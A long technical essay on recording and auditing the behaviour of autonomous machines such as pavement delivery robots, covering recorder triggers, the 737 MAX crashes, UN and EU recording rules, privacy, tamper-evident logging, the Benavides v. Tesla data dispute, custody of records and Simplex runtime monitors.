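| Everything | 7.34 MB/s | 26.4 GB | 220 MB |

A robot that works ten hours a day would produce 264 GB of data a day, or about 96 TB a year. The trace alone would come to about 526 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk, so it makes sense to keep the whole trace for a long time and hold the raw data in a buffer that continually overwrites itself. When something triggers a save, the robot keeps 30 seconds from the buffer, perhaps 20 before the trigger and 10 after. Twenty saves a day would take 4.4 GB, and each would take about three minutes to upload over a 10-megabit mobile connection.

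A specification for recording near misses, from a focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2022), goes some way toward dropping the raw data. It reduces storage and bandwidth by concentrating on the outputs of the perception system. Such data would be good for counting how often robots pass too close to people, provided the perception is right. It would not help explain the case of the salt-covered camera, because the scooter never appeared in the outputs.

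### Triggers and the events they miss

A jolt is an unreliable trigger for saving a recording, because a serious accident can jolt a robot less than uneven paving does. Suppose a 40-kilogram robot travelling at its full speed of 1.5 metres per second knocks away an elderly man's half-kilogram walking stick. The robot slows by about 2 centimetres per second. If that takes a twentieth of a second, the deceleration is about 0.4 m/s², and a raised paving slab could easily produce several times as much. A threshold low enough to detect the collision would save a file at every uneven slab, while a higher one would miss an accident that may have left the man on the ground.

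Engineers describe this trade-off with two measures. Precision is the share of saved files that contain a real event, and recall is the share of real events that the trigger catches. TRL, a British transport research company, uses both to compare measures of events in its *In use monitoring of AVs Minimum Dataset Specification*. Suppose the robot has two real contacts in a week and a sensitive trigger saves 100 files, two of which record the contacts. The trigger's recall is 100% and its precision is 2%, and the files take up 22 GB. A strict trigger that saves one file and catches one contact has 100% precision but only 50% recall.

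The same problem has come up for lorries and buses. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper by the associations of vehicle makers and parts suppliers, argues that a vehicle's last stop, the activation of its safety systems and sudden deceleration are unreliable signs of a crash, and that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing this kind of data over several months. The associations would rather use the airbag system, or some new independent trigger, alongside detected collisions. Their members would have to pay for the storage, so they have an interest in limiting it, but the arithmetic supports their concern about false alarms. Relying on airbags could miss collisions with cyclists, however, because a 20-tonne lorry that hits a 90-kilogram cyclist loses less than half a percent of its speed, which is unlikely to inflate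 an airbag.

A near miss involves no jolt. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a November 2025 proposal by the European Commission for a time-to-collision trigger in the UN rules. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, so a cyclist 6 metres away and closing at 4 metres per second is 1.5 seconds from impact. The delivery robot could save its buffer whenever this time fell below two seconds, but it can calculate the time only for objects it has detected. If the software missed the cyclist, and the cyclist swerved and fell, the trigger would not fire and the robot would soon overwrite the images that could have revealed the mistake.

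At least one trigger should therefore work without the perception software. A pressure-sensitive bumper would detect contact with the walking stick, and a remote assistant or a passer-by could press a button. The robot could also save one randomly chosen 30-second clip per hour, or 2.2 GB over a ten-hour day, so that an auditor could estimate how often the software misses people. Some reports will arrive hours later, for example when a daughter calls about her father's fall. A separate loop containing only camera footage would take 90 GB for a ten-hour day, which is small enough for the operator to keep until the following day.

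### The Boeing 737 MAX: two sensors fitted, one used

A recorder is most valuable when it stores information that the machine had but did not use. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both Boeing aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, seemed too high. A vane on each side of the nose measured this angle, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one of them.

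The flight recorder on the Lion Air aircraft stored readings from both angle-of-attack vanes. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS relied on the left vane and pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots tried to raise it. The recorder held 69 hours of data from 19 flights, so investigators could see that the same difference had appeared on the previous flight, just after engineers replaced the left vane. They concluded that a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement. They could not determine whether the engineers had tested it properly after fitting it, which a calibration record should show.

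According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report (2019), the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second shortly after take-off, while the right vane's stayed near 15. The recorder also captured a change in the left vane's heater state a few seconds later. The data showed that the left vane's signal was wrong, but not why. The investigators eventually blamed an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board argued that something, most likely a bird, had struck the vane.

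The flight recorder on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft stored the automatic commands separately from the movement of the tail surface they controlled. The third command to push the nose down produced no movement, which was consistent with the pilots having switched off the motor that moves the surface, as Boeing's procedure required. With a record of the commands alone, investigators might have concluded that the surface had moved.

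Comparing the two vanes' readings would have exposed the problem on both flights before MCAS first acted. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on one aircraft and 59 on the other. In the redesigned software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two readings alone cannot show which vane is wrong, although 74.5 degrees is implausibly high for an airliner that has just taken off. But the computer can stop acting on both readings and warn the pilots without identifying the faulty vane. Boeing had designed a warning for such a disagreement, but it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, which neither of these aircraft had.

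This is a reason to record the readings from every sensor on the delivery robot, including those the software ignored, and to note which sensor the software relied on. The operator could also compare the camera and lidar readings every night. If they have differed by 40 centimetres since Tuesday, a technician can inspect the robot before anyone gets hurt.

### The legal minimum

The law generally requires much less than this. The most detailed recording rules apply to road vehicles. A builder of pavement robots can use them as a model, but not as a complete specification.

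UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while a driver remains available to take over. UNECE, the United Nations commission whose vehicle forum develops these regulations, requires each such car to have a data storage system that records at least 16 kinds of event:

- activation of the system, and deactivation by the driver
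- a demand that the driver take over, with one of eight reasons
- reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre
- a detected collision, and the signal that triggers the separate crash recorder
- a severe failure of the vehicle or of the lane-keeping system
- the start, end and abandonment of a lane change, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing

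Each entry must include the date, the time to within one second, and the reason, if there is one. An investigator must also be able to identify the software that was installed. The current version of the regulation has been in force since January 2023. Under one of its best provisions, the driver cannot activate the system unless the recorder is working. An operator could do the same for robots by keeping any with a faulty recorder in the depot.

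The entries contain no speeds, positions, detected objects or images. Their timing may also be off by one second, in which a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels 36 metres. The separate crash recorder covers the car's motion, but UN Regulation 160 excludes the date, time, location, driver and vehicle identity from its scope. Investigators can retrieve the two records together for the 30 seconds before the crash recorder's trigger. The records might show that the system was in control and began an emergency manoeuvre just before impact, but not whether it had mistaken a stationary lorry for a bridge. These limits reflect the purpose of the rules. UNECE reports that the responsible working party accepted that the data could help to decide liability but did not regard that as the primary goal.

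Regulation 157 does not set a retention period. New entries overwrite the oldest, and a footnote cites a study in which 2,500 timestamps correspond to six months of use, or about 14 a day. A car that generated 50 a day would fill the same storage in 50 days.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader regulation for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The regulation, numbered 185 in draft, is not yet in force. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the draft fails if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it could take effect is late January 2027.

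The new recorder would come much closer to what an investigator needs. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* calls for timestamped records of events such as leaving the operating domain, and for continuous data on vehicle dynamics and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. A correction the drafters proposed in April, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would make images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a parallel UN text for countries with different approval systems would also oblige manufacturers to supply the information needed to interpret the data. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and certain light vehicles, according to the categories listed in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), but not small robots on the pavement. Like any recorder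 that relies on triggers, this one would also keep no images of an event that doesn't set one off.

China's mandatory standard on data storage for automated driving, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), took effect earlier, on 1 January 2026. A standard for driver-assistance systems, where a human still drives, includes data recording and applies from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Wider safety requirements for automated passenger and goods vehicles follow on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. These standards do not cover pavement robots either.

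The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is more relevant to the delivery robot because it covers most machines that are not approved as road vehicles. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must allow data to be recorded on how its safety software makes safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year after collection. A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years after each upload. The Regulation does not list the fields to record or require raw sensor data. Both records are only for showing a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with the rules. The Regulation does not give people injured by the robot a right to see them.

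The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties have been postponed and will not apply before December 2027. The Act specifies in detail what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their bodies or faces, so a robot's builder would have to decide what counts as an event. Cars and lorries fall under their own approval law, and the logging duty does not apply to them directly.

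A builder who meets these minimum periods could still lose the evidence too soon. In England, an injured person normally has three years to start a claim, six times the AI Act's six-month minimum. An operator would be wise to keep the full record of any reported injury until those three years have passed, and to keep the ordinary trace for longer than six months.

### The ethical black box and the privacy objection

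In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the machine's internal state. They thought investigators would need the recorder to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. They and their colleagues later published a draft open standard for social robots, with fields for sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions. A common format would let outside investigators read the record without relying on the manufacturer's software.

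*Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary practice from the engineering society SAE, makes a similar case for road vehicles, noting that without a human driver, the driving system's data could be the only first-hand record of a collision. The comparison with aviation has limits, because a national agency may spend a year or more investigating an airliner crash, but nobody will spend that long on a minor injury like a bruised ankle. For most robot accidents, the findings will be limited to what a claims manager can establish in an afternoon, so the record has to be easy to use as well as complete.

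The main objection to recording what a street robot senses is that it also puts the public under surveillance. The robot films people who never agreed to deal with its operator, including children and people entering a clinic, and others may use the footage for purposes unrelated to accidents. In 2023, 404 Media reported that Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots in Los Angeles, had given the police footage recorded by a robot that people had tried to steal. Few would object to that use, but the same cameras could help identify everyone at a demonstration.

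Keeping less data is part of the answer. The 30-second buffer discards nearly all the footage, and the trace contains no faces. The day-long camera loop is harder to defend, but it would still be within 72 hours. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices (2020), operators should have stronger reasons for keeping recordings longer than that. Even without faces, a trace that shows an adult leaving the same front door at 7:40 every weekday probably identifies that person.

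Blurring faces in recordings protects bystanders but makes the recordings somewhat less useful as evidence. An investigator may want to know whether a bystander had seen the robot, and the perception software may respond differently to a blurred face in a replay. The operator could blur the copies that staff use every day and restrict access to the originals to investigators.

As another compromise, Regulation 157 requires data retrieved with the crash record to omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the vehicle or its user where national law demands it, and to give only the interval between each event and the trigger. This preserves the order of events, which is mostly what an engineer needs, but prevents anyone from matching the record to a shop's security footage by timestamp.

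A legal limit on how footage can be used would address the surveillance worry more directly. International aviation rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings outside accident investigations, and lawmakers could protect robot footage in the same way. But if only regulators could see the footage, the man who lost his walking stick, who may need it more than anyone, would have to rely on the operator's account of what it showed. An exception for people with a plausible injury claim would solve this, provided they can reach the operator before the robot overwrites the images. The robot should therefore display a staffed phone number.

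## Protecting the record from loss and alteration

The company that keeps a robot's record often has the most to lose from it. Suppose a delivery robot slides on frost and breaks a woman's ankle. The trace gives the temperature as 1°C, but the operator is only allowed to run its robots above 3°C. The operator could change the 1 to a 4, hiding its breach and leaving the manufacturer to explain why the brakes failed in permitted weather. If customers pay on recorded evidence of delivery, the operator also has a smaller, daily incentive to falsify records.

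The manufacturer could delete the entry showing that its software mistook a child for a bin, and blame a dirty lens. A thief would want to erase the robot's last positions and the pictures of his face. An intruder who takes over the robot's computer may want to remove signs of the break-in, and can write false entries from then on. Any company that holds a record can also simply claim that it cannot find it. Cryptography can expose most kinds of alteration, but protecting against loss requires another copy.

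### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes. A change of one digit in the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)

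Here e_i is the i-th entry in the log and h_0 is an agreed starting value. The robot combines h_0 with the first entry to get h_1, then h_1 with the second entry to get h_2, and so on. An auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored hashes.

Suppose the robot writes one entry for each of the first four stages of the loop, five times a second, which makes 576,000 entries over an eight-hour shift. If someone changes the temperature in entry 300,000, the entry's stored hash no longer matches. Deleting an entry or swapping two also breaks the chain. An entry can contain the hash of a camera image instead of the image, so the robot can overwrite the image later without damaging the log. If a copy of the image survives, anyone can use the hash to check that it matches the original.

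However, calculating the hashes requires no secret key, so an operator with the whole log can change entry 300,000, recalculate every later hash, and produce a chain that looks valid. At about 48 microseconds per entry, rebuilding the chain for the entire shift would take less than half a minute. The chain is therefore useful only if someone other than the operator knows the original last hash.

A hash chain is also awkward for verifying a single entry. To connect entry 300,000 to the final hash of the shift, an auditor needs the 276,000 entries that follow it. At 2 kilobytes each, these total about 550 megabytes and reveal everything the robot did that afternoon. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The robot hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains.

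To prove that the third of eight entries belongs to the tree, someone supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: the hash of the fourth entry, the joint hash of the first two, and the joint hash of the last four. The auditor combines them with the third entry in the right order and checks that the result equals the root. The proof grows by one hash each time the number of entries doubles. Nineteen doublings cover only 524,288 entries, so proving one of the 576,000 entries from the robot's shift takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The contents of the other entries stay private.

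### Forward-secure keys and publication

A secret key can stop an intruder from rebuilding the chain, but one who takes over the robot will probably find the key. Forward-secure keys limit the damage. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a log of this kind in 1999. The robot starts the day with a key k_0, and a trusted party holds a copy. The robot uses the current key to calculate a tag for each entry, which nobody can calculate without that key. At a fixed interval, such as every second, it computes the next key as k_(t+1) = H(k_t) and erases the old one.

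Someone who breaks in at 14:00 finds only the key for that second. The hash can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover earlier keys or forge tags on earlier entries. But whoever holds k_0 can calculate every later key and forge the whole day's entries. If the manufacturer installed k_0 and kept a copy, the scheme protects the record from thieves and intruders but not from the manufacturer. Forward-secure signatures use separate keys for signing and checking, so the auditor doesn't have to be trusted with a secret. They still depend on the robot erasing its old signing keys.

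Sending the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals guards against a dishonest operator. If the licensing office receives a hash at 14:00, the operator can't later change any earlier entry without creating a mismatch with that hash. Publishing the hashes also exposes a fork, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows one to its insurer and the other to the licensing office. Each version is internally consistent, so nobody can detect the fork by examining only one.

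Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a record on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, a hash chain, and signatures. Signatures rank highest because outsiders can check them without relying on the original system. But publication is probably more important for protecting against an operator that holds its own signing key, because the operator can sign a second version of the log.

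| Protection | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Changed, deleted or swapped entries, if the later hashes stay as they were | A chain rebuilt from the altered entry onwards; a change to the last entry |
| Merkle tree | A change to any entry under a root that the auditor trusts | A new tree with a new root |
| Forward-secure keys | Forgery of old entries by someone who breaks in later | Forgery by whoever holds the first key; entries written after the break-in |
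| Publication of the latest hash | Any rewriting of what the hash covers, including a fork | Changes made before the next publication |

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and published hashes in a logger for software agents. They tested it by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed both at the last entry because no later hash depended on it. Adding Merkle trees exposed all of them, but only published hashes exposed forks of the log. The chain did well partly because the simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged, whereas a determined operator would change them too.

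The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. Most of the extra storage came from a more detailed record format, and the hashes and batch data took up only 36 bytes. At 20 entries a second, logging would take about a millisecond of every second. Every hundredth entry took about 30 milliseconds because it also involved signing a message for publication. That would be 15% of the robot's 200-millisecond cycle, so the signing has to happen outside the control loop. The tests used an Apple computer and mostly artificial data, and a robot's processor may be slower.

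Bindschaedler and colleagues published their hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They estimated a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries if they published once every 100 entries on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices. At that rate, the delivery robot would publish every five seconds, which would cost about $13 a shift. Publishing as often on Ethereum itself would cost almost $40,000 a shift. An operator could instead combine the hashes of all its robots in one tree and publish the root once a minute. On the cheaper network, this would cost about $1.10 a shift for the whole fleet, regardless of its size.

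A blockchain's advantage is that nobody has to agree beforehand on whom to trust. If the city permit already names the licensing office as the recipient, sending it the hash by ordinary message is simpler and costs almost nothing. A commercial timestamping service, which signs each hash with the time it arrived, would also work. The researchers did not test their system against these alternatives.

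How often the robot publishes a hash of its log matters more than how it publishes it. If it publishes once a minute and hits someone 50 seconds after the last publication, the operator can still alter the record of the 50 seconds leading up to the collision. The robot should therefore send the latest hash as soon as its bumper registers a contact. The recipient also has to notice when a hash doesn't arrive on time, since the operator could delay publication until it had altered the log.

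### False entries and missing entries

All these methods protect only entries that the robot has already written. If the thermometer reads 4°C when the true temperature is 1°C, the chain will preserve the wrong number. After a break-in, an intruder can add false entries with correct hashes and tags. A published hash shows that a record existed, but nobody can recover the contents from it if the only copy is lost.

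The record may also have gaps because the robot never made some entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee completeness, because an action that bypasses it leaves no trace. Missing entries are easier to detect with a robot that runs on a fixed cycle than with a software agent, which acts at irregular times. If a robot makes 20 entries a second, the auditor expects 576,000 from an eight-hour shift, and a total of 575,800 means that ten seconds are missing. Counting entries would not catch a robot that someone had altered to write harmless entries while it did something else.

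### Signed sensor data

A builder can protect the data before it reaches the log by putting a signing key inside each sensor. A camera with such a key signs every frame together with the time and a running number, so an auditor can tell that the frame came from that camera and that nobody replaced it on the way to the log. A common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, so four cameras each recording 30 frames a second would add under 8 kilobytes a second, or about 0.3% of the size of their compressed video.

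A signature on the original frame will not match the compressed version that the operator keeps. Either the camera has to compress the video before signing it, or the auditor has to trust the component that compresses it.

A valid signature also does not prove what was in front of the lens. The camera will sign an image of a grey smear of salt, or of a photograph of an empty pavement that someone holds up to it. It may even sign an image it did not take. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the authentication service for its Z6III camera, and later revoked the certificates, after a photographer used the multiple-exposure function to get a valid signature on such an image.

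### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation shows which software a computer loaded. As the robot starts up, each program hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip adds that hash to a running total with the same kind of formula as a hash chain. An auditor sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the total together, using a key that the software can't read. The random number prevents the robot from replaying an old answer. If the total matches the published value for version 4.2, the robot loaded version 4.2.

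A basic attestation chip costs a few dollars and can also make missing entries less likely, if the software it attests includes the component through which every command must pass. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this for their recorder but have not built it. With this design, the auditor could check that the running code matches a published version instead of relying on the operator's promise to keep the log on. An attack that takes over the approved software after it starts would still go unnoticed.

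The operator also has the robot in its depot every night, with enough time to open the case. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from secure areas of Intel and AMD server processors in an attack they called TEE.fail. They used equipment that cost less than $1,000, which they attached to the memory. The security of a robot's chip will depend on its design, but an auditor should not assume that attestation can withstand an operator who has tools and time alone with the robot.

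### Proofs of model execution

A cryptographic proof of execution can show that a particular neural network produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the network's weights. The manufacturer publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights before the robot enters service. Later, a program translates the network's calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that the committed weights, the input and the output satisfy them. An outsider can check this proof much faster than the manufacturer can create it.

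The time needed to produce a proof has fallen quickly but is still long for a robot. Liu, Xie and Zhang reported in *zkCNN* (2021) that a proof for an image-recognition network with 15 million parameters took 88.3 seconds to produce and 59 milliseconds to check. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported 2.2 seconds for a network of the same type. At that speed, a robot that makes five decisions a second would need 11 seconds of proving for every second of driving. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a time of just under 15 minutes for one run of a large language model with 13 billion parameters.

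Proving only the decisions in dispute makes more sense. Thirty seconds of driving contain 150 decisions, which would take five and a half minutes to prove at 2.2 seconds each. A proof is worthwhile only if the manufacturer refuses to show its weights to an expert who is bound by confidentiality and could rerun the network. Many proof systems also use rounded numbers, so they prove the output of a slightly different calculation from the one the robot ran.

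Attestation and proofs of execution establish which computation ran, but not that its inputs were accurate. If salt on the lens hid the scooter, even a flawless proof would show only that version 4.2 of the perception software found no obstacle in a smeared grey image. A manufacturer could use this to show that it did not swap the software after the accident, but it would not help the child's parents find out who should have cleaned the lens.

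### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked car and then two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

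The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) gives the best account of what happened to the crash data. After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs the relevant data into one file, called a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla's system indexes the snapshot by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer, unpacks it and spreads the contents across its servers, where a second index lists them by trip. Tesla can then use the data to make a video of what the car detected and commanded.

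Benavides's family sued in 2021 and Angulo in 2022. Starting in May 2023, they asked Tesla for the crash data and video. Tesla found recordings from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It said neither index listed a snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. It also said it could not examine the car's computers because it understood that the Florida Highway Patrol had them. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla told the court it had no further log data.

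The families obtained the computers from the police in August 2024, and both sides inspected them that October. Tesla produced more log data but still no snapshot. The families' experts then recovered the whole snapshot from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had held the snapshot from the start. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how a hacker working for the families found the data.

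The families accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot, trying to delete it from its servers and steering the police away from it. They asked the court either to decide the case in their favour or to treat Autopilot as defective without a trial on that point. Tesla replied that it had searched diligently where a snapshot should be, and that missing it was a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. It said it had never encountered such circumstances before and offered to pay the families' expenses.

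In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence". She also found that the delay had not harmed the families' case, because they had all the data three months before the trial. But she called Tesla's failure to find the data in time negligent, and ordered the company to pay the fees and costs of producing and testing the snapshot and the video.

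According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, a highway patrol investigator testified that a Tesla lawyer had told him what to write in his request for data. The reply included call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the Autopilot data. In June 2019 the investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data was corrupted. The technician swore that he had not switched on the Autopilot computer that day, but the families' expert found that someone had. Electrek goes further than the judge in concluding that Tesla lied.

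Some reports also confuse this case with one in which a court found, in October 2025, that Tesla had wilfully disregarded orders to hand over documents. CleanTechnica (2025) shows that the October order relied on Florida's state court rules and concerned internal test reports.

The recovered data helped both sides describe the crash. According to Electrek, the data showed that Autopilot was steering, that the driver neither braked nor steered, and that the car issued no urgent demand to take over. The car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering. Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone had caused the crash because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. It also said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision.

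In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the families, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The families had earlier offered to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

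It is hard to tell how much the missing snapshot contributed to that sum. Tesla complained that three witnesses had testified only about its handling of the data. It said the judge had ruled this irrelevant to punitive damages but let the families' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla's "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla also quoted one of the families' experts, who had told the press she thought the jury awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up. Tesla asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or lower damages. The judge refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

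Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). That limit would reduce them to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) shows.

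The families' problem was finding the record, and nobody showed that Tesla had altered it, so a receipt from an outside party would have helped them but a hash chain would not. The car's computer still contained the name of the snapshot file, a checksum (a hash of its contents) and evidence that Tesla's server had acknowledged it, but the computer was in police storage for five years. If the car had also sent these few hundred bytes to a regulator on the night of the crash, the families could have named the file in 2023. Tesla could not then have concluded that the car had sent nothing, whether or not that was an honest mistake.

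The car also deleted its own copy once the server had acknowledged the upload. The experts could recover the data because deleting a file removes it from the computer's list of contents but leaves the data in place until something overwrites it. A delivery robot that returned to work the next morning would probably have overwritten it within hours. A robot should therefore keep its copy of a saved recording until two separate organisations have confirmed that they each have a copy.

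### Who should hold the record

The manufacturer can usually make the best use of the data, because it knows the format and has the software to read it. It also needs recordings from every fleet to find faults in its products. But as a likely defendant, it has a reason to hold back damaging recordings, and outsiders may be unable to read the data without its help. Fortune (2018) reported that only Tesla could decode the data from a Model X that hit a highway barrier in California that year. A contract can require the manufacturer to give a decoder and its documentation to another party before the first robot goes into service.

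The operator knows which robot was where, receives the complaints and has to explain accidents to the licensing office. It can preserve a recording within minutes of a phone call. But it has as much to hide as the manufacturer, and a small operator may go out of business before the three-year limit for an injured person to make a claim has passed.

An insurer is used to keeping evidence for years and wants accurate records to set premiums. If it insures only the operator, it could be a reasonable custodian in a dispute between the operator and the manufacturer, but it would be a poor one in a claim by the woman with the broken ankle, because it would have to pay her.

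A regulator has no money at stake in the claim, can compel companies to cooperate and will probably outlast them. But the amount of data is an obstacle. If each robot saved 20 clips a day, a fleet of 1,000 would send the regulator 4.4 terabytes daily, much of it footage of people in the street, many of whom would object to a public authority keeping it. Hashes are far easier to handle, because one a minute from a robot on an eight-hour shift comes to about 15 kilobytes and contains no pictures of anyone.

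An escrow agent is an independent company that stores the record and releases it only on agreed conditions, such as a court order or a reported injury. It has no direct stake in the outcome of a dispute, although the operator probably pays its bill. At a typical cloud price of about two US cents per gigabyte a month, storing a robot's clips from the past 30 days would cost under $3 a month, before the agent's fee.

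The agent should hold only encrypted copies, but an operator with the only key can withhold the record by losing that key. A well-known technique splits a key into three shares, any two of which can restore it. The operator, the insurer and the licensing office could hold one each. Bindschaedler and colleagues also give each entry its own key, so that an auditor can read three entries without seeing the rest. The entry keys in each batch come from a master key, and a court that obtained the master key could read the whole batch, which for the delivery robot would be five seconds of driving.

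For most fleets, dividing the work is probably better than having a single custodian. The operator can keep the full record for daily use, the escrow agent can hold encrypted copies of the trace and the saved clips, and the licensing office can keep the hashes and upload receipts. The office should also test the arrangement, perhaps by picking a receipt at random once a month and giving the operator a day to produce the recording. If a faulty index makes the search fail, an engineer can repair the index before anyone needs the recording for a claim.

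## Checking a decision before the machine acts on it

A record cannot prevent a collision, so the delivery robot also needs a check after its decision software has chosen a command and before the wheels respond. The check should work even when that software is wrong. Builders often leave a large neural network unverified and use a much simpler component to filter its commands before they reach the motors.

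### Simplex: two controllers and a monitor

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller does the everyday driving, though nobody has proved it safe. A fallback controller does something much simpler, such as braking. A runtime monitor tests each command from the complex controller and gives control to the fallback if the command fails the test. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating software while a system was running.

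*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the monitor as a filter. It takes the machine's state and the main controller's proposed command, and passes on either that command or a safer one. It doesn't need to know how the controller chose the command, so the manufacturer can install a new planner without verifying the monitor again. Simplex replaces an unsafe command entirely, while some other filters change it only as much as necessary, for example by cutting the speed from 1.5 to 1.1 metres per second.

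The monitor has to look ahead. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the fallback can still prevent the collision. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test based on this idea, in which the monitor works out what would happen if the complex controller kept control for one more interval and the fallback then took over. If the machine would stay safe, the command can go ahead.

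### How much room the robot needs

For the delivery robot, this test comes down to stopping distance. Let v be its speed, b its braking, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between checks, including any delay in the sensors and brakes. In the worst case, the monitor approves a command and the planner then accelerates as hard as it can until the next check. The robot covers εv + Aε²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of v + Aε. The fallback then brakes, which takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b). Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for approving a command, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle:

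d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it brakes whenever this condition fails. The proof covers both straight and curved paths.

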